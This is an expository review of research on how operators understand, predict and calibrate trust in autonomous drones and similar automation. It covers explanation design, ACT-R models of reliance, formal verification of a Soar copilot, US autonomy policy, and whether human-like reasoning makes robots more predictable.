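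*Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships* (Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that proposes ways to stop small hostile drones under tight deadlines. Under certain conditions, the system can also act without approval, which can confuse operators who do not understand those conditions. It also does not explain why a particular response is unavailable against a particular drone.

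Barber and colleagues want operators to be able to ask the system questions aloud, which could ease the load on their eyes. They would also let operators with different experience turn the amount of information up or down. They acknowledge that a person who trusts the software too much may turn off the details that would have revealed its mistakes.

### Forecasting a vehicle that has gone silent

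When the link drops, the vehicle can no longer report its state, reasons or forecasts. Kilgore and Voshell note that a typical display marks where and when the link was lost but leaves the operator to work out what the vehicle will do next. To do that, the operator must know each vehicle's lost-link procedure. One vehicle may continue its mission for a while, another may hold its heading and altitude indefinitely, and a third may fly straight to an emergency landing site.

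Their alternative display shows where the vehicle lost contact, which procedure it has loaded, how far it has probably got and where it will go if it regains contact. In their example, the vehicle is heading to an emergency landing site but would turn toward its next waypoint as soon as contact returned. An operator who expected this turn would not mistake it for a fault.

The operator's console, not the vehicle, produces the forecast, so the vehicle may act differently from the forecast. For example, if a river-rescue drone lost its link just before reporting a victim with no rescuers nearby, the console would show it flying home while it stayed over the river. Such mismatches are easier to prevent when the vehicle follows a fixed procedure.

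A vehicle that interprets its situation is therefore more useful out of contact, but also harder to predict. The console could run a copy of the vehicle's software to predict its choices, but the copy would lack whatever the vehicle had observed since the link was lost. The display would be less misleading if it showed both possibilities (return if the drone has found nobody, stay if it has found someone) and became less specific the longer the drone was out of contact. Kilgore and Voshell present their display as a design and do not report testing whether it helps operators predict the behaviour of a vehicle that is out of contact.

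### Explaining before and after the mission

Because operators have little time during a mission, Barber and colleagues propose giving part of the explanation before and after it. They divide an operator's experience into initial training, followed by a repeated cycle of briefing, mission and debriefing. Training would cover what the software is for and how it works. The briefing would apply this to the coming mission, and the debriefing would review what the software did and correct the operator's mental model.

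The counter-drone system's permitted responses could be explained at each level of the SAT model. Level 1 lists the responses that the system may currently use against a hostile drone. Level 2 gives the rule of engagement that permits or forbids each one. Level 3 predicts which responses will become available as the drone moves, for example when it enters a defended zone. An operator who learned the rules in the briefing may need only the list and the prediction during the mission, and can still get the full rule with one click or one spoken question.

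The same division would suit the search drone. A briefing could warn that the detector sometimes mistakes a ball for a person, and that today's search area includes two football pitches. During the mission, marking any detection near a pitch would be enough to remind the operator. In the debriefing, the operator could review the false detections alongside the drone's working memory at the time, and learn to recognise similar cases.

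Operators forget what they learn in briefings, and a software update can make it wrong. Briefings also can't cover drone behavior that nobody expected, which is when operators most need an explanation. The level 2 display is therefore still necessary, even if experienced operators rarely open it.

Barber and colleagues propose an experiment to find out which stage matters most. One group would receive the additional explanations at all four stages, another at none, and each of the other four groups at all but one. Repeating the cycle would show whether trust, reliance and shared understanding changed with experience. The paper reports no results for this experiment.

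They recognise that an operator needs some information to do the job. Removing the hostile drone's position or the list of permitted responses would make the task harder for reasons unrelated to understanding the software. They therefore suggest keeping this basic information and varying the explanations of how the system reaches its decisions.

The design has another weakness, which resembles Debrief's problem with two sufficient reasons. If training and briefing teach the same rule, operators who receive only one will still learn it. Removing either would make no difference, and the researchers might conclude that neither matters. Adding groups that receive explanations at only one stage would show what each stage can achieve by itself, which would help a designer who can include only one.

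## Matching trust to what the vehicle can do

Displays, briefings and explanations can all change how much an operator trusts a vehicle, but the change helps only if it brings trust closer to what the vehicle can do. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted automated controllers too little and rejected them when they could have helped. A designer who tries to increase trust may keep operators from rejecting useful automation, but may also make them less likely to intervene when it fails.

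### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. People base their trust in automation on information about its performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended.

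An operator of the search drone might know that its detector has been right nine times out of ten on hillsides (performance), that it looks for upright shapes of a certain size (process), and that its designers meant it for open country (purpose). The operator couldn't tell from the hillside record alone how well the detector would work on a crowded beach, but could guess from how it works that folded parasols would cause false detections.

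Trust that rests on several kinds of information tends to be more stable, according to Lee and See. An operator who knows only the drone's record may stop using it after two false detections in a row, while one who also knows why parasols confuse it can discount false detections caused by parasols and keep using it inland.

People also infer one kind of information from another, and can get it wrong. An operator who watches a drone do well will form some idea of how it works. Most people watching the Munich drone curve around a missile site would have wrongly assumed that it had planned the detour.

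Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to the vehicle's abilities. Lee and See describe research in which dominant people tended to like computers that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive people preferred "Perhaps you should do this". A designer could therefore make a drone more acceptable to its operator by rewording its messages, without improving its detector.

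### Relying on the vehicle at the right times

Suppose a vehicle classifies objects correctly 90% of the time in clear air and 60% of the time in haze. The operator, looking at the same images without help, is right 75% of the time in both. The two conditions are equally common, and for each object the operator uses either the vehicle's answer or their own.

| When the operator relies on the vehicle | Correct in clear air | Correct in haze | Correct overall |
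|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Never | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Only in clear air | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Only in haze | 75% | 60% | 67.5% |

Over 1,000 objects, an operator who never relies on the vehicle makes 250 mistakes, and so does one who always relies on it. Persuading an operator to switch from never to always would therefore not reduce mistakes. An operator who relies on the vehicle only in clear air makes 175 mistakes, while one who relies on it only in haze makes 325, even though both use it equally often.

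An operator who correctly believes that the vehicle is right 75% of the time on average still can't decide when to use it. Lee and See would say that this trust lacks specificity, because it does not change with the conditions. They use "resolution" for how finely trust distinguishes levels of ability. An operator who puts the vehicle's accuracy at 76% in clear air and 74% in haze has noticed the difference, but their trust has poor resolution, and they might reasonably conclude that the weather hardly matters.

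The operator also has to recognise haze. If they judge the air correctly with probability q, and rely on the vehicle whenever they think it is clear, then:

overall accuracy = 67.5% + 15% × q

Guessing the weather (q = 0.5) gives 75%, the same as ignoring it, while judging it correctly nine times out of ten gives 81%. Haze around the drone may be hard to see from a control room many kilometres away, so a visibility reading could help the operator more than another sentence of explanation.

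The benefit of relying on the vehicle only in clear air depends on how often haze occurs. If one object in five appears in haze, always relying on the vehicle gives 84% correct decisions, and relying on it only in clear air gives 87%. Every mistake counts equally in these figures, but in a search, dismissing a real detection is far worse than stopping to inspect a ball.

### What operators report and what they do

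Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and Lee and See warn against using one to measure the other. Workload, confidence in one's own skill and lack of time all affect whether a person acts on trust. An operator may distrust a drone's detector but accept its answers because three other drones need attention. An operator with nothing else to do may examine every image despite trusting the detector.

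Researchers usually measure trust by asking for ratings. Different questionnaires can give different results, as they did in Boyce and colleagues' squad robot experiment, and two widely used trust scales are only weakly related. Ratings can also suggest the opposite of how people behave. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues that Lee and See review, people who scored as more complacent about automation on a questionnaire detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%. Even a clear rise in the Munich pilots' trust would not have shown whether they relied on the drones at the right moments.

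To measure reliance, researchers record each decision whether to use the vehicle's answer and compare it with whether that answer was right. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) uses two scores. Positive predictive power is how often the automation was right when the person relied on it, and negative predictive power is how often it would have been wrong when the person did not.

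Lebiere and colleagues regard these scores as direct measures of calibration, but the scores can mislead when the alternative to the automation is imperfect. In the haze example, the operator who relies on the vehicle only in clear air has a positive predictive power of 90% but a negative predictive power of only 40%, because the vehicle would have been right about 60% of the objects in haze. This habit is still the best of the four because the operator judges objects in haze better than the vehicle does, which neither score measures.

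### A simulated operator that learns from experience

Lebiere and colleagues built an ACT-R model of a person deciding whether to rely on an automated aid. They based it on an experiment in which 16 people searched aerial images from drones for a red circle. Before each image opened, the participant chose whether an automated assistant or a human commander would supply an arrow meant to point toward the circle. The assistant supplied the arrow immediately but was right in only 70% of trials. The commander was always right but took five seconds.

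To help with the choice, the screen showed the age of the drone's data, the number of sensors that had detected the target, or both. The assistant failed whenever the data were more than 24 hours old or only one sensor had detected the target. Participants who saw both the age and the number of sensors could learn to predict every failure, but some failures would look random to those who saw only the age.

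The model stores each trial as a memory of what the screen showed, which helper it chose and what happened. The outcome includes whether the arrow was right and how long the search took. On a new trial, the model estimates how long the search would take with each helper by blending the times it remembers. For a quantity such as time, this comes down to a weighted average:

V = P₁v₁ + P₂v₂ + … + Pₙvₙ

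Here V is the expected search time, v₁ to vₙ are the remembered times, and P₁ to Pₙ are weights that add up to 1. As usual in ACT-R, a memory has more weight if it is recent or often used. It also has more weight if its data age and sensor count are similar to those on the screen.

Suppose the model stores three searches with the assistant in similar conditions. Two took 3 seconds each and have weights of 0.5 and 0.3. The third took 15 seconds because the arrow was wrong, and it happened some time ago, so its weight is 0.2. The expected time is 5.4 seconds. If the expected time with the commander is 8 seconds, the model selects the assistant. If the failure had been the latest search, with a weight of 0.5, the expected time with the assistant would be 9 seconds and the model would select the commander.

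The model then estimates in the same way whether the arrow will be right, decides whether to follow it, and stores the result as a new memory. It has no separate mechanism for trust. All its predictions about the assistant come from its memories of individual searches, starting with three practice trials that the researchers gave it, which took 3, 8 and 15 seconds.

Lebiere and colleagues asked the model for its overall estimate of the assistant's reliability and compared this with people's ratings:

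| Information on screen | People's average rating | Model's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Age of data | 75% | 77% |
| Number of sensors | 74% | 80% |
| Both, as text | 82% | 80% |
| Both, as a graphic | 80% | 81% |

The match is close, and Lebiere and colleagues report that the model's predictive power scores match people's well too. They left ACT-R's settings at their defaults, so the fit did not come from adjusting them. But they developed the model using these same people's data, so a fair test would need new participants. In three of the four conditions, people's ratings also varied more from one person to the next than the model's estimates did, so the model predicts the average operator better than any particular one.

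Both people and the model overestimated the assistant's reliability, which was 70%. The model does this because it learns how well the assistant performs only from the trials in which it uses the assistant. When both facts were on the screen, the assistant was right in 82% of those trials, so an estimate of about 80% fits the model's data. People may overestimate the assistant for the same reason. An operator who is good at avoiding a detector's failures will see few of them, and may tell a colleague that the detector is more reliable than it is.

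The model's estimate of 80% also does not reflect its poor decisions. The model still chose the assistant in about half the trials in which the assistant was going to fail, even though both facts were on the screen and the information there was enough to predict every failure.

### When the vehicle becomes less reliable

According to *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, people often fail to adjust their trust when an agent's reliability changes. Lebiere and colleagues used their model to predict how the timing of a change affects reliance. In some simulations, they lowered the assistant's overall reliability from 70% to about 63% without changing the information on the screen. They either scattered the additional failures across all the trials or put them all in the first third. In other simulations, they made the assistant more reliable than usual in the first third,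 or made the commander less reliable.

| Change | Chose commander (age shown) | Chose commander (sensors shown) | Chose commander (both shown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 32% | 19% |
| More failures, scattered | 40% | 40% | 27% |
| More failures, early | 49% | 49% | 34% |
| Fewer failures, early | 16% | 22% | 13% |
| Commander less reliable, early | 10% | 15% | 10% |

Early failures did more lasting damage than scattered ones because the model had few good experiences to offset them. When the researchers put the additional failures in the middle third, the results were much the same as when they scattered them, so bunching did not explain the greater damage from early failures.

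Early success also made the model turn to the commander less often, mostly in trials where the assistant was going to fail. If people learn in the same way, an operator who trains on easy searches in good weather will use the detector too much when conditions get worse. Trainers could prevent this by including a realistic share of failures from the first day.

Lebiere and colleagues call the model's response to scattered failures rational because its use of the commander rose roughly in proportion to the drop in reliability. That is doubtful for trials in which the screen showed recent data and several sensors, since the assistant was still right 90% of the time in them. Based on search times in the model's practice trials, using the assistant would then have taken 4.2 seconds on average, compared with 8 for the commander, so an operator who had learned what those two facts meant should have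 kept using the assistant. The model instead became more likely to choose the commander when the assistant would have been right.

Lebiere and colleagues write that the model's estimates of reliability fell significantly with the early failures, but their own table lists them at 81% to 83%, slightly above the estimates without the change. If the table is right, the model used the assistant less while rating it no lower, and a researcher relying on ratings would have missed the drop in use.

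The model also predicts what happens when the display changes. When it was trained with only one of the two facts and then given both, it chose an assistant that was about to fail almost 60% of the time, instead of about half. Training with both facts and then removing one helped. With only the age of the data left, the model's negative predictive power was 65%, compared with 47% when it had never been given the sensor count. This suggests that operators should learn on the fuller display even if they will later use a simpler one.

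Lebiere and colleagues are partly interested in deliberate attacks. An enemy who could disrupt a drone's detector only briefly might want the operator to keep relying on it during the attack, or to give up on it for the rest of the mission. The simulations suggest that an early attack is the better way to make the operator give up on the detector.

None of these predictions comes from an experiment on people. To test them, researchers would need to follow people's judgements from one trial to the next while reliability changes. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* describes experiments of this kind by Hutchinson and colleagues, in which participants gave a new estimate of reliability after each experience with the automation. Such data would show whether people, like the model, give early failures too much weight. An operator in the field may learn more slowly than the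 participants or the model, because hours may pass before anyone finds out whether the object the drone dismissed was a person.

### Proving what a Soar copilot will do

Learning how reliable a vehicle is from experience is slow and sometimes dangerous. For some properties, engineers can use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model of the software always behaves as specified. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) applied it to a Soar program that acts as copilot in a simulated aircraft for short flights over cities, with a human pilot making the final decisions.

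In one scenario, tall buildings make the GPS position unreliable. The copilot compares the positions from GPS, a laser scanner and a motion sensor, and treats a sensor as unreliable if the position it gives is too far from both of the others. It then warns the pilot, who can agree or disagree. In the other scenario, the pilot sees a damaged vehicle on the landing pad and aborts the landing, and the copilot proposes another site and explains why.

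The researchers first wrote down what the pilot and the copilot should each do, then used a tool called AGREE to prove that a team behaving this way would have certain properties. For example, if the pilot disagrees that the sensor in use is unreliable, the aircraft keeps using it. This proof depends on the copilot behaving as specified, so they also had to check the Soar program itself. They wrote a translator that turns its rules into the language of the model checker nuXmv, which searches the states a program can reach and either confirms that a property holds or returns a sequence of steps that violates it, called a counterexample.

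The researchers ran 50 such checks on the two scenarios. Together with the simulations and the proofs about the team, these uncovered nine errors, five of them in the copilot's design. One came from a missing equals sign. A rule covered throttle settings above and below 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, so the throttle went past its maximum of 1.0. A person could read that rule many times without noticing the gap, so the readability of a program's rules is a poor basis for trusting it.

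In another, more serious error, the Soar program let the copilot recommend switching to a sensor without checking that the new sensor was reliable, although the specification required this. A pilot who knew only that the team's design had passed its proofs would have expected the copilot to make this check. The researchers did prove that the program keeps the same sensor until one is faulty and the pilot agrees to change, but they acknowledge that this does not exactly match the original requirement.

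The translation can also introduce errors. At one point, a variable with the wrong type caused the model checker to confirm properties that were false. The researchers caught the error because they were also testing properties that should have failed.

These proofs also depend on assumptions about the aircraft and the pilot. Without a description of how the aircraft responds, the model checker returned impossible counterexamples, such as an aircraft at full throttle that never left the ground. The researchers therefore added details from the flight simulator, including how throttle affects altitude. They also assumed that the pilot answers every sensor warning, and left late or missing answers for future work. The proofs therefore do not cover missed warnings, which are most likely when the pilot is busy and most needs the copilot's help.

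Learning is also left for future work. If the copilot used chunking to add rules during a flight, it would no longer be the program the researchers had checked.

A successful proof gives the pilot a short, dependable statement, such as "if you disagree, the sensor will not change". The statement holds in haze as well as in clear air, provided the proof's assumptions hold, and the pilot can use it without any experience with the copilot. But the proof covers what the copilot does with its sensor readings, not whether they are correct. If two sensors are wrong in the same way, their readings agree and the copilot treats both as reliable. Likewise, engineers could prove that a search drone always tells its operator before leaving its route, but not that the object it follows is a person.

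### What official rules ask of operators

For US weapons, the main policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version in January 2023. It requires people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). This duty implies knowing the system's limits as well as its controls. For example, an operator who doesn't know that a classifier's performance drops from 90% to 60% in haze can hardly take appropriate care with it.

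These rules may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline at 3 September. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update.

CSIS, a Washington research institute, wants the new version to treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. If the department agreed, an operator's duty of care could extend to software that had chosen the target before the vehicle took off. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* proposes smaller changes, mainly clearer definitions, because people often use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. An operator who must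 approve each action needs different knowledge from one who can only veto it.

The Pentagon also has six principles for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo, which encourage verification and real-time monitoring. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, and that some projects were at an early stage. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.

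Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Without monitoring, a classifier that was right 90% of the time in tests could fall to 60% in a hazier region, and its operators would keep trusting the old figure.

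## Does human-like reasoning make a vehicle easier to understand?

If operators could predict a vehicle by asking "What would I do in its place?", they would need fewer on-screen explanations and less experience of its failures. John Laird wrote in *Toward Cognitive Robotics* (2009) that Soar is easy to predict because it thinks as people do. Brüggenwirth and colleagues believe something similar about the Munich group's artificial cognitive units, and think an operator and a drone should be able to share work much as two human operators would.

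The Munich researchers had found that people aboard a simulated helicopter had severe problems guiding drones from waypoint to waypoint, so the group let them assign whole tasks instead. That is a good reason to let operators communicate with a drone in terms of tasks, but a conventional planner can accept tasks too.

### Shared representations and a game of hide and seek

Trafton, Schultz and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory propose a testable version of the claim in *Children and robots learning to play hide and seek*. Their "representational hypothesis" is that a system will collaborate better with people if its representations and processes resemble a person's.

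They give three reasons for making robots reason like people. First, robots usually store positions as coordinates and matrices, which people don't think in, so something has to translate between the two and may lose information. Second, a robot that works efficiently but behaves in unnatural or "martian" ways will disturb the people around it. Third, some jobs depend on knowing how people think; a robot searching for hidden snipers, for example, should know how people hide. This third reason concerns how well the robot does its job, and it would hold even if nobody could follow the robot's reasoning.

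Their evidence comes from one child, a researcher's daughter. She could play a credible game of hide and seek at three and a half, when children can barely work out what another person sees. The researchers proposed that she had learned which objects she could get inside or under. They built an ACT-R model of this, and a robot running the model hid much as she did. They then based a seeking model on the hiding model, which they count as support for their hypothesis.

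It shows that the same knowledge can serve both tasks. To show that people collaborate better with such a robot, the researchers would have needed people to play both with it and with a robot that searched by conventional methods. The robot still needed translation, because ACT-R chose the hiding place but a conventional planner took the robot there, using a map in which every cell held an arrow pointing along the most efficient path.

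### How an operator might use the resemblance

Human-like reasoning could make a vehicle easier to understand in two ways, the simpler of which is by giving it and its operator a shared vocabulary. If a drone stores the goal "identify the object" and the belief "object unverified", its display can show both unchanged. Kennedy, Bugajska and colleagues (2007) note that a spatial representation suited to navigation may not suit work with people. For example, a drone may store a grid of occupied cells, while its operator thinks in terms such as "behind the barn".

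The other way is simulation. Kennedy and Trafton, in *Using Simulations to Model Shared Mental Models*, observe that good team members seem able to simulate what their teammates will do. In *"Like-Me" Simulation as an Effective and Cognitively Plausible Basis for Social Robotics*, Kennedy, Bugajska and colleagues (2009) give a robot this ability by having it use its own knowledge and capabilities as a model of another agent. To predict a drone, the operator has to do the simulating instead, by imagining having the drone's goal and beliefs, deciding what to do, and expecting the drone to do the same.

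An operator can mispredict a drone by getting its goal or beliefs wrong, or because the drone chooses differently from a person who shared them. Suppose the operator gets the goal and beliefs right 80% of the time, and in 90% of those cases the drone chooses as the operator would. If a correct prediction requires both, the operator predicts correctly 72% of the time. A better display that raised the first figure to 95% would raise this to about 86%. With the old display, software that always matched the operator's choice would raise it only to 80%. The software could matter more with other starting figures, so the two rates need to be measured separately.

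People seem to predict what others will do from their goals. In *Theory of Minds* (2019), participants watched three hunters in a simple simulated world and chose each one's most likely next action. A model that inferred the hunters' goals and alliances from their behaviour matched these predictions well, and better than a model in which each hunter only reasons a fixed number of steps about the others. But this kind of prediction requires only that the hunters pursue their goals sensibly, which an efficient route planner also does, whether or not its calculations resemble human thought.

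### Four objections

People have limited insight into their own reasoning. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, yet none of them mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. A drone that reasoned as people do could similarly mislead its operators about why it made a choice.

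A defender of human-like software can reply that people predict one another by assuming sensible goals and beliefs, without an accurate account of each other's mental processes. Designers can also copy only the part of human thinking that people can describe, as TacAir-Soar's developers did with fighter tactics. This is a good reply, but it weakens the case for imitating human reasoning. If the benefit comes from familiar goals and beliefs, the software needs those in a form the operator can see, and its inner steps don't have to resemble a person's.

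Human-like reasoning can also lead operators to assume that a vehicle has abilities it lacks, such as the foresight that the Munich drone's curved path suggested. Brüggenwirth and colleagues say that operators in dangerous missions expect drones to act in a highly optimised way, but their early software did not do this.

Training could correct such expectations. Researchers who reviewed theories of how people learn concepts recommend showing people a robot in varied surroundings and letting them see it fail (Robotics 24/7, *MIT, Harvard Researchers Examine Cognitive Theories to Clarify Robot Explanations*). An operator who had watched the Munich drone fly in loops would stop assuming that it plans ahead. But the same training would help with any software, and operators may need more of it for a drone that seems human, because they start with more assumptions.

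Copying human limits makes software harder to predict, as ACT-R's forgetting would in a search drone. People are also inconsistent even when they forget nothing important. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues had air traffic controllers solve each conflict between aircraft six times, rotating the scene so that the controllers would not recognise it. A few controllers were highly consistent. Most varied in which aircraft they turned, which way they turned it, or how far apart they kept the two aircraft, and a program that faithfully copied one of them would vary too.

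Designers can avoid this problem by leaving these limits out, as the Munich group did. A program that always made a controller's most common choice might be easier for that controller to predict than a colleague, but it would also be less like a person.

Software that plans in an unfamiliar way can still be understandable. *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (2017) proposes that a robot keep a model of its human partner's mental state and use it when choosing what to sense, plan and do. The robot could then predict when an action would surprise the operator, and either explain the action or choose another. Trafton and colleagues would object that this brings back the translation they wanted to avoid. But their own robot shows that translation can work. Experiments would need to test whether it loses something an operator needs.

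### Making an efficient robot predictable

In *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018) tested whether a robot can become more predictable without reasoning more like a person. The observer knew that the robot had to visit several targets, but not in what order. An ordinary planner takes the shortest route, while theirs looks for a route whose first stop makes the order of the rest obvious, even if the route is longer.

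To do this, the planner needs an estimate of what people expect. It assumes that they expect a roughly efficient robot, and gives the probability P that an observer who has seen the first stop will guess the rest:

P = e^(−βc) / (e^(−βc₁) + e^(−βc₂) + … + e^(−βcₙ))

Here c is the length of the remaining route the robot will take, and c₁ to cₙ are the lengths of all the possible remaining routes, including that one. β measures how strongly the observer expects the robot to be efficient. When β is zero, the observer considers every route equally likely, and as β grows, the observer becomes surer that the robot will take the shortest one.

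Suppose the search drone has to photograph four barns, and β is 1 when distances are in kilometres. If it first flies 2 kilometres to the nearest barn, the shortest remaining route is 10 kilometres and the next shortest is 10.2. If we ignore much longer routes, the operator has a 55% chance of guessing the remaining route correctly. If the drone instead starts with a barn 3 kilometres away, the shortest remaining route is 9.5 kilometres and the next shortest is 12.5. The chance of guessing correctly rises to 95%, but the total flight is 12.5 kilometres instead of 12.

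In an online experiment, 200 people each saw none, one or two of a robot's stops and then predicted the rest, for each of three robots. One robot took the shortest route, one planned for an observer who had seen one stop, and one planned for an observer who had seen two. People who had seen one stop predicted best with the robot that planned for one, while people who had seen none did best with the shortest route. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.87 with people's actual success.

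Fisac and colleagues then had 14 people work with a real robot that visited five targets in sequence. Participants steered a small second robot to jam a sensor at the third, fourth and fifth targets before the first robot arrived, so a wrong guess about the order could make the mission fail. They completed significantly more missions with the robot that planned for an observer than with the efficient one, and 12 of the 14 preferred it.

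In the online experiment, one participant wrote of the robot that planned for one observed stop, "he thinks like me", and another compared it to "a logical and rational human". The robot searched through routes and scored each one with a formula, which is not how the participants think. People may call a machine human-like because they can predict it. If so, an operator's impression that a drone "thinks like me" is poor evidence of how its software works.

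The researchers chose layouts where the three robots took different routes and where planning for the observer should help most. The benefit would probably be smaller on an average set of barns, where the shortest route may already be the obvious one. Everyone knew the robot's goal, and the robot never made a mistake. The experiment compared two kinds of efficient planner, so it shows that a planner can be predictable without resembling human thinking. It didn't test a human-like planner, which might have done better or worse than either.

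People also did not always prefer the robot that was easier to predict. Those who had seen two stops tended to predict best with the robot that planned for two, though its lead over the robot that planned for one was not statistically significant. They still ranked the one-stop robot first overall, and many found the two-stop robot's opening moves confusing. An operator who sees a drone set off in an odd direction might intervene before the move begins to make sense.

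*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) reports a similar benefit from modelling the observer. A person and an AI each moved through their own environment and scored only if both reached the same kind of target, a red star or a green triangle. One AI trained by playing with copies of itself, a second trained with a model of how people behave, and a third trained with a model that included what people believe about the AI's intentions. In an experiment with 300 people, the second AI scored significantly better than the first (p = 0.0166), and the third better than the second (p < 0.0001). The third AI may have made its intention clearer or adapted better to its partner, and the joint score can't separate these explanations. The difference matters to an operator because a drone is easier to understand only if it makes its intention clear.

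### Predicting people and predicting scripts

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) comes closer to comparing a human mind with a program. Ten people acted out ten simple routines without seeing the code that defined them. Another 25 people watched the first 20 steps of a person's behaviour and predicted the next five. In a separate study, participants made the same kind of prediction about a scripted agent running that code.

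The researchers also built a system, ROTE, that writes short programs to explain observed behaviour and uses them to predict what comes next. It predicted people's next actions about as accurately as other people did. For routine behaviour, guessing the script may therefore work as well as imagining someone's beliefs and goals. A drone that flies the same pattern every day could be easy to predict just because it follows a routine.

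The design is useful for testing vehicles because people and programs perform the same routines and observers predict both in the same way. The comparison is still confounded, because each person acted out their own interpretation of a routine and so could differ from the script in what they did as well as in how they decided to do it. The routines were also simple, and an operator mostly needs help when a drone does something unusual.

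### Human conventions in a card game

Researchers have compared human-like and learned teammates most often in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players can see their partners' cards but not their own, and may give only a few kinds of hint, such as pointing out all the red cards. A hint helps only if the partner understands why the player gave it.

Some Hanabi programs follow rules based on human conventions. Others learn by playing millions of games with copies of themselves and can develop habits that no person would recognise. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), people considered the rule-based programs better teammates, even though the learned ones had come to perform slightly better. The best rule-based program averaged 15 points out of 25 with people, while pairs of people on one website averaged 17.

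That program used human conventions, but it also had an explicit model of its human partner, and either could explain its success. Sharing conventions with people is also more like sharing a language than sharing a way of thinking. A drone that always circled a confirmed victim clockwise and a possible one anticlockwise would be easy for a trained crew to understand, whatever reasoning it used to identify them.

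*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 241 people played a card game with eight programs and rated them on qualities such as trust and predictability. The team's final score only weakly predicted which programs people liked. How well a program worked with other AI programs was a better predictor, as was how often it made moves that looked irrational, such as discarding a card known to be playable.

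Programs built on human conventions can still make moves that could confuse a human partner. In games between programs, SmartBot, which follows common human conventions, threw away cards it knew were playable about 0.4% of the time, while one learned program almost never did. SmartBot also prefers to play cards it has identified when its partner doesn't know it has identified them, and a human partner could easily mistake this for a reckless guess.

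The experiment leaves the main question open because Siu and colleagues had to exclude the programs that imitate human players, which their developers had not made public. The eight programs also differed in skill, training method and conventions all at once, so comparing any two of them cannot isolate the effect of human-like reasoning.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used a narrower set of partners. Each of 94 people played two games with another person, two with a rule-based program derived from human play, and two with a learned program. The games with another person provide a human benchmark, but the learned program was trained by playing with the rule-based one, so it may have picked up some human-like patterns of play. The study used the games to develop questionnaires about cooperation, which can measure whether a partner seemed cooperative but not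 whether anyone could predict its next hint.

Calling a teammate "AI" can matter as much as how the teammate behaves. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), groups of three worked together on a control task, and some groups were told that an expert human was an advanced AI. These groups did significantly worse than groups without a supposed AI, even though the "AI" reasoned like a human. Over time, participants still came to find it more helpful and trustworthy. The label may not explain the whole difference in performance, because the expert may have behaved differently from an ordinary teammate. Still, a comparison of two drones is fair only if both are described to operators in the same way.

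### Air traffic controllers and their own solutions

Two experiments with air traffic controllers used tasks closer to supervising a vehicle. In the first, which Westin and colleagues summarise, 16 controllers received advice on how to keep aircraft apart. Some of it was a disguised replay of a solution the same controller had used earlier. Controllers accepted this advice more often, agreed with it more, and responded to it faster than they did with advice that did not match their own solutions.

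A replay comes from real human thinking, in this case the controller's own, but the advice also contained the answer the controller preferred. Controllers might have welcomed the same answer just as much from a conventional program. They also did not have to predict the next piece of advice or find mistakes in it.

Westin and colleagues ran their experiment as part of MAHALO, a project on whether automation should conform to the person, be transparent, or both. They varied conformity and transparency separately, which few other studies have done. The advice came from a model of the controller's own habits, a model of the whole group's habits, or an algorithm that used neither and was designed to keep aircraft safely separated with little deviation from the flight path. The display showed the recommended heading alone, with a diagram of the conflict, or with both the diagram and a written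 explanation. Each controller saw all nine combinations in each of two conflicts. The researchers analysed results from 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

| Place and conflict | Advice that controllers agreed with more |
|---|---|
| Italy, first | Optimised, over personal and group |
| Italy, second | Depended on the display |
| Sweden, first | Personal and optimised, over group |
| Sweden, second | Personal and group, over optimised |

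The display had no overall effect, but there was a trend toward controllers agreeing less with the advice when explanations were fuller. Westin and colleagues plausibly suggest that this was because the diagram and text showed how far apart the advice would keep the aircraft, so controllers who wanted a different distance could see that they disagreed. Less agreement may therefore mean that the explanation worked.

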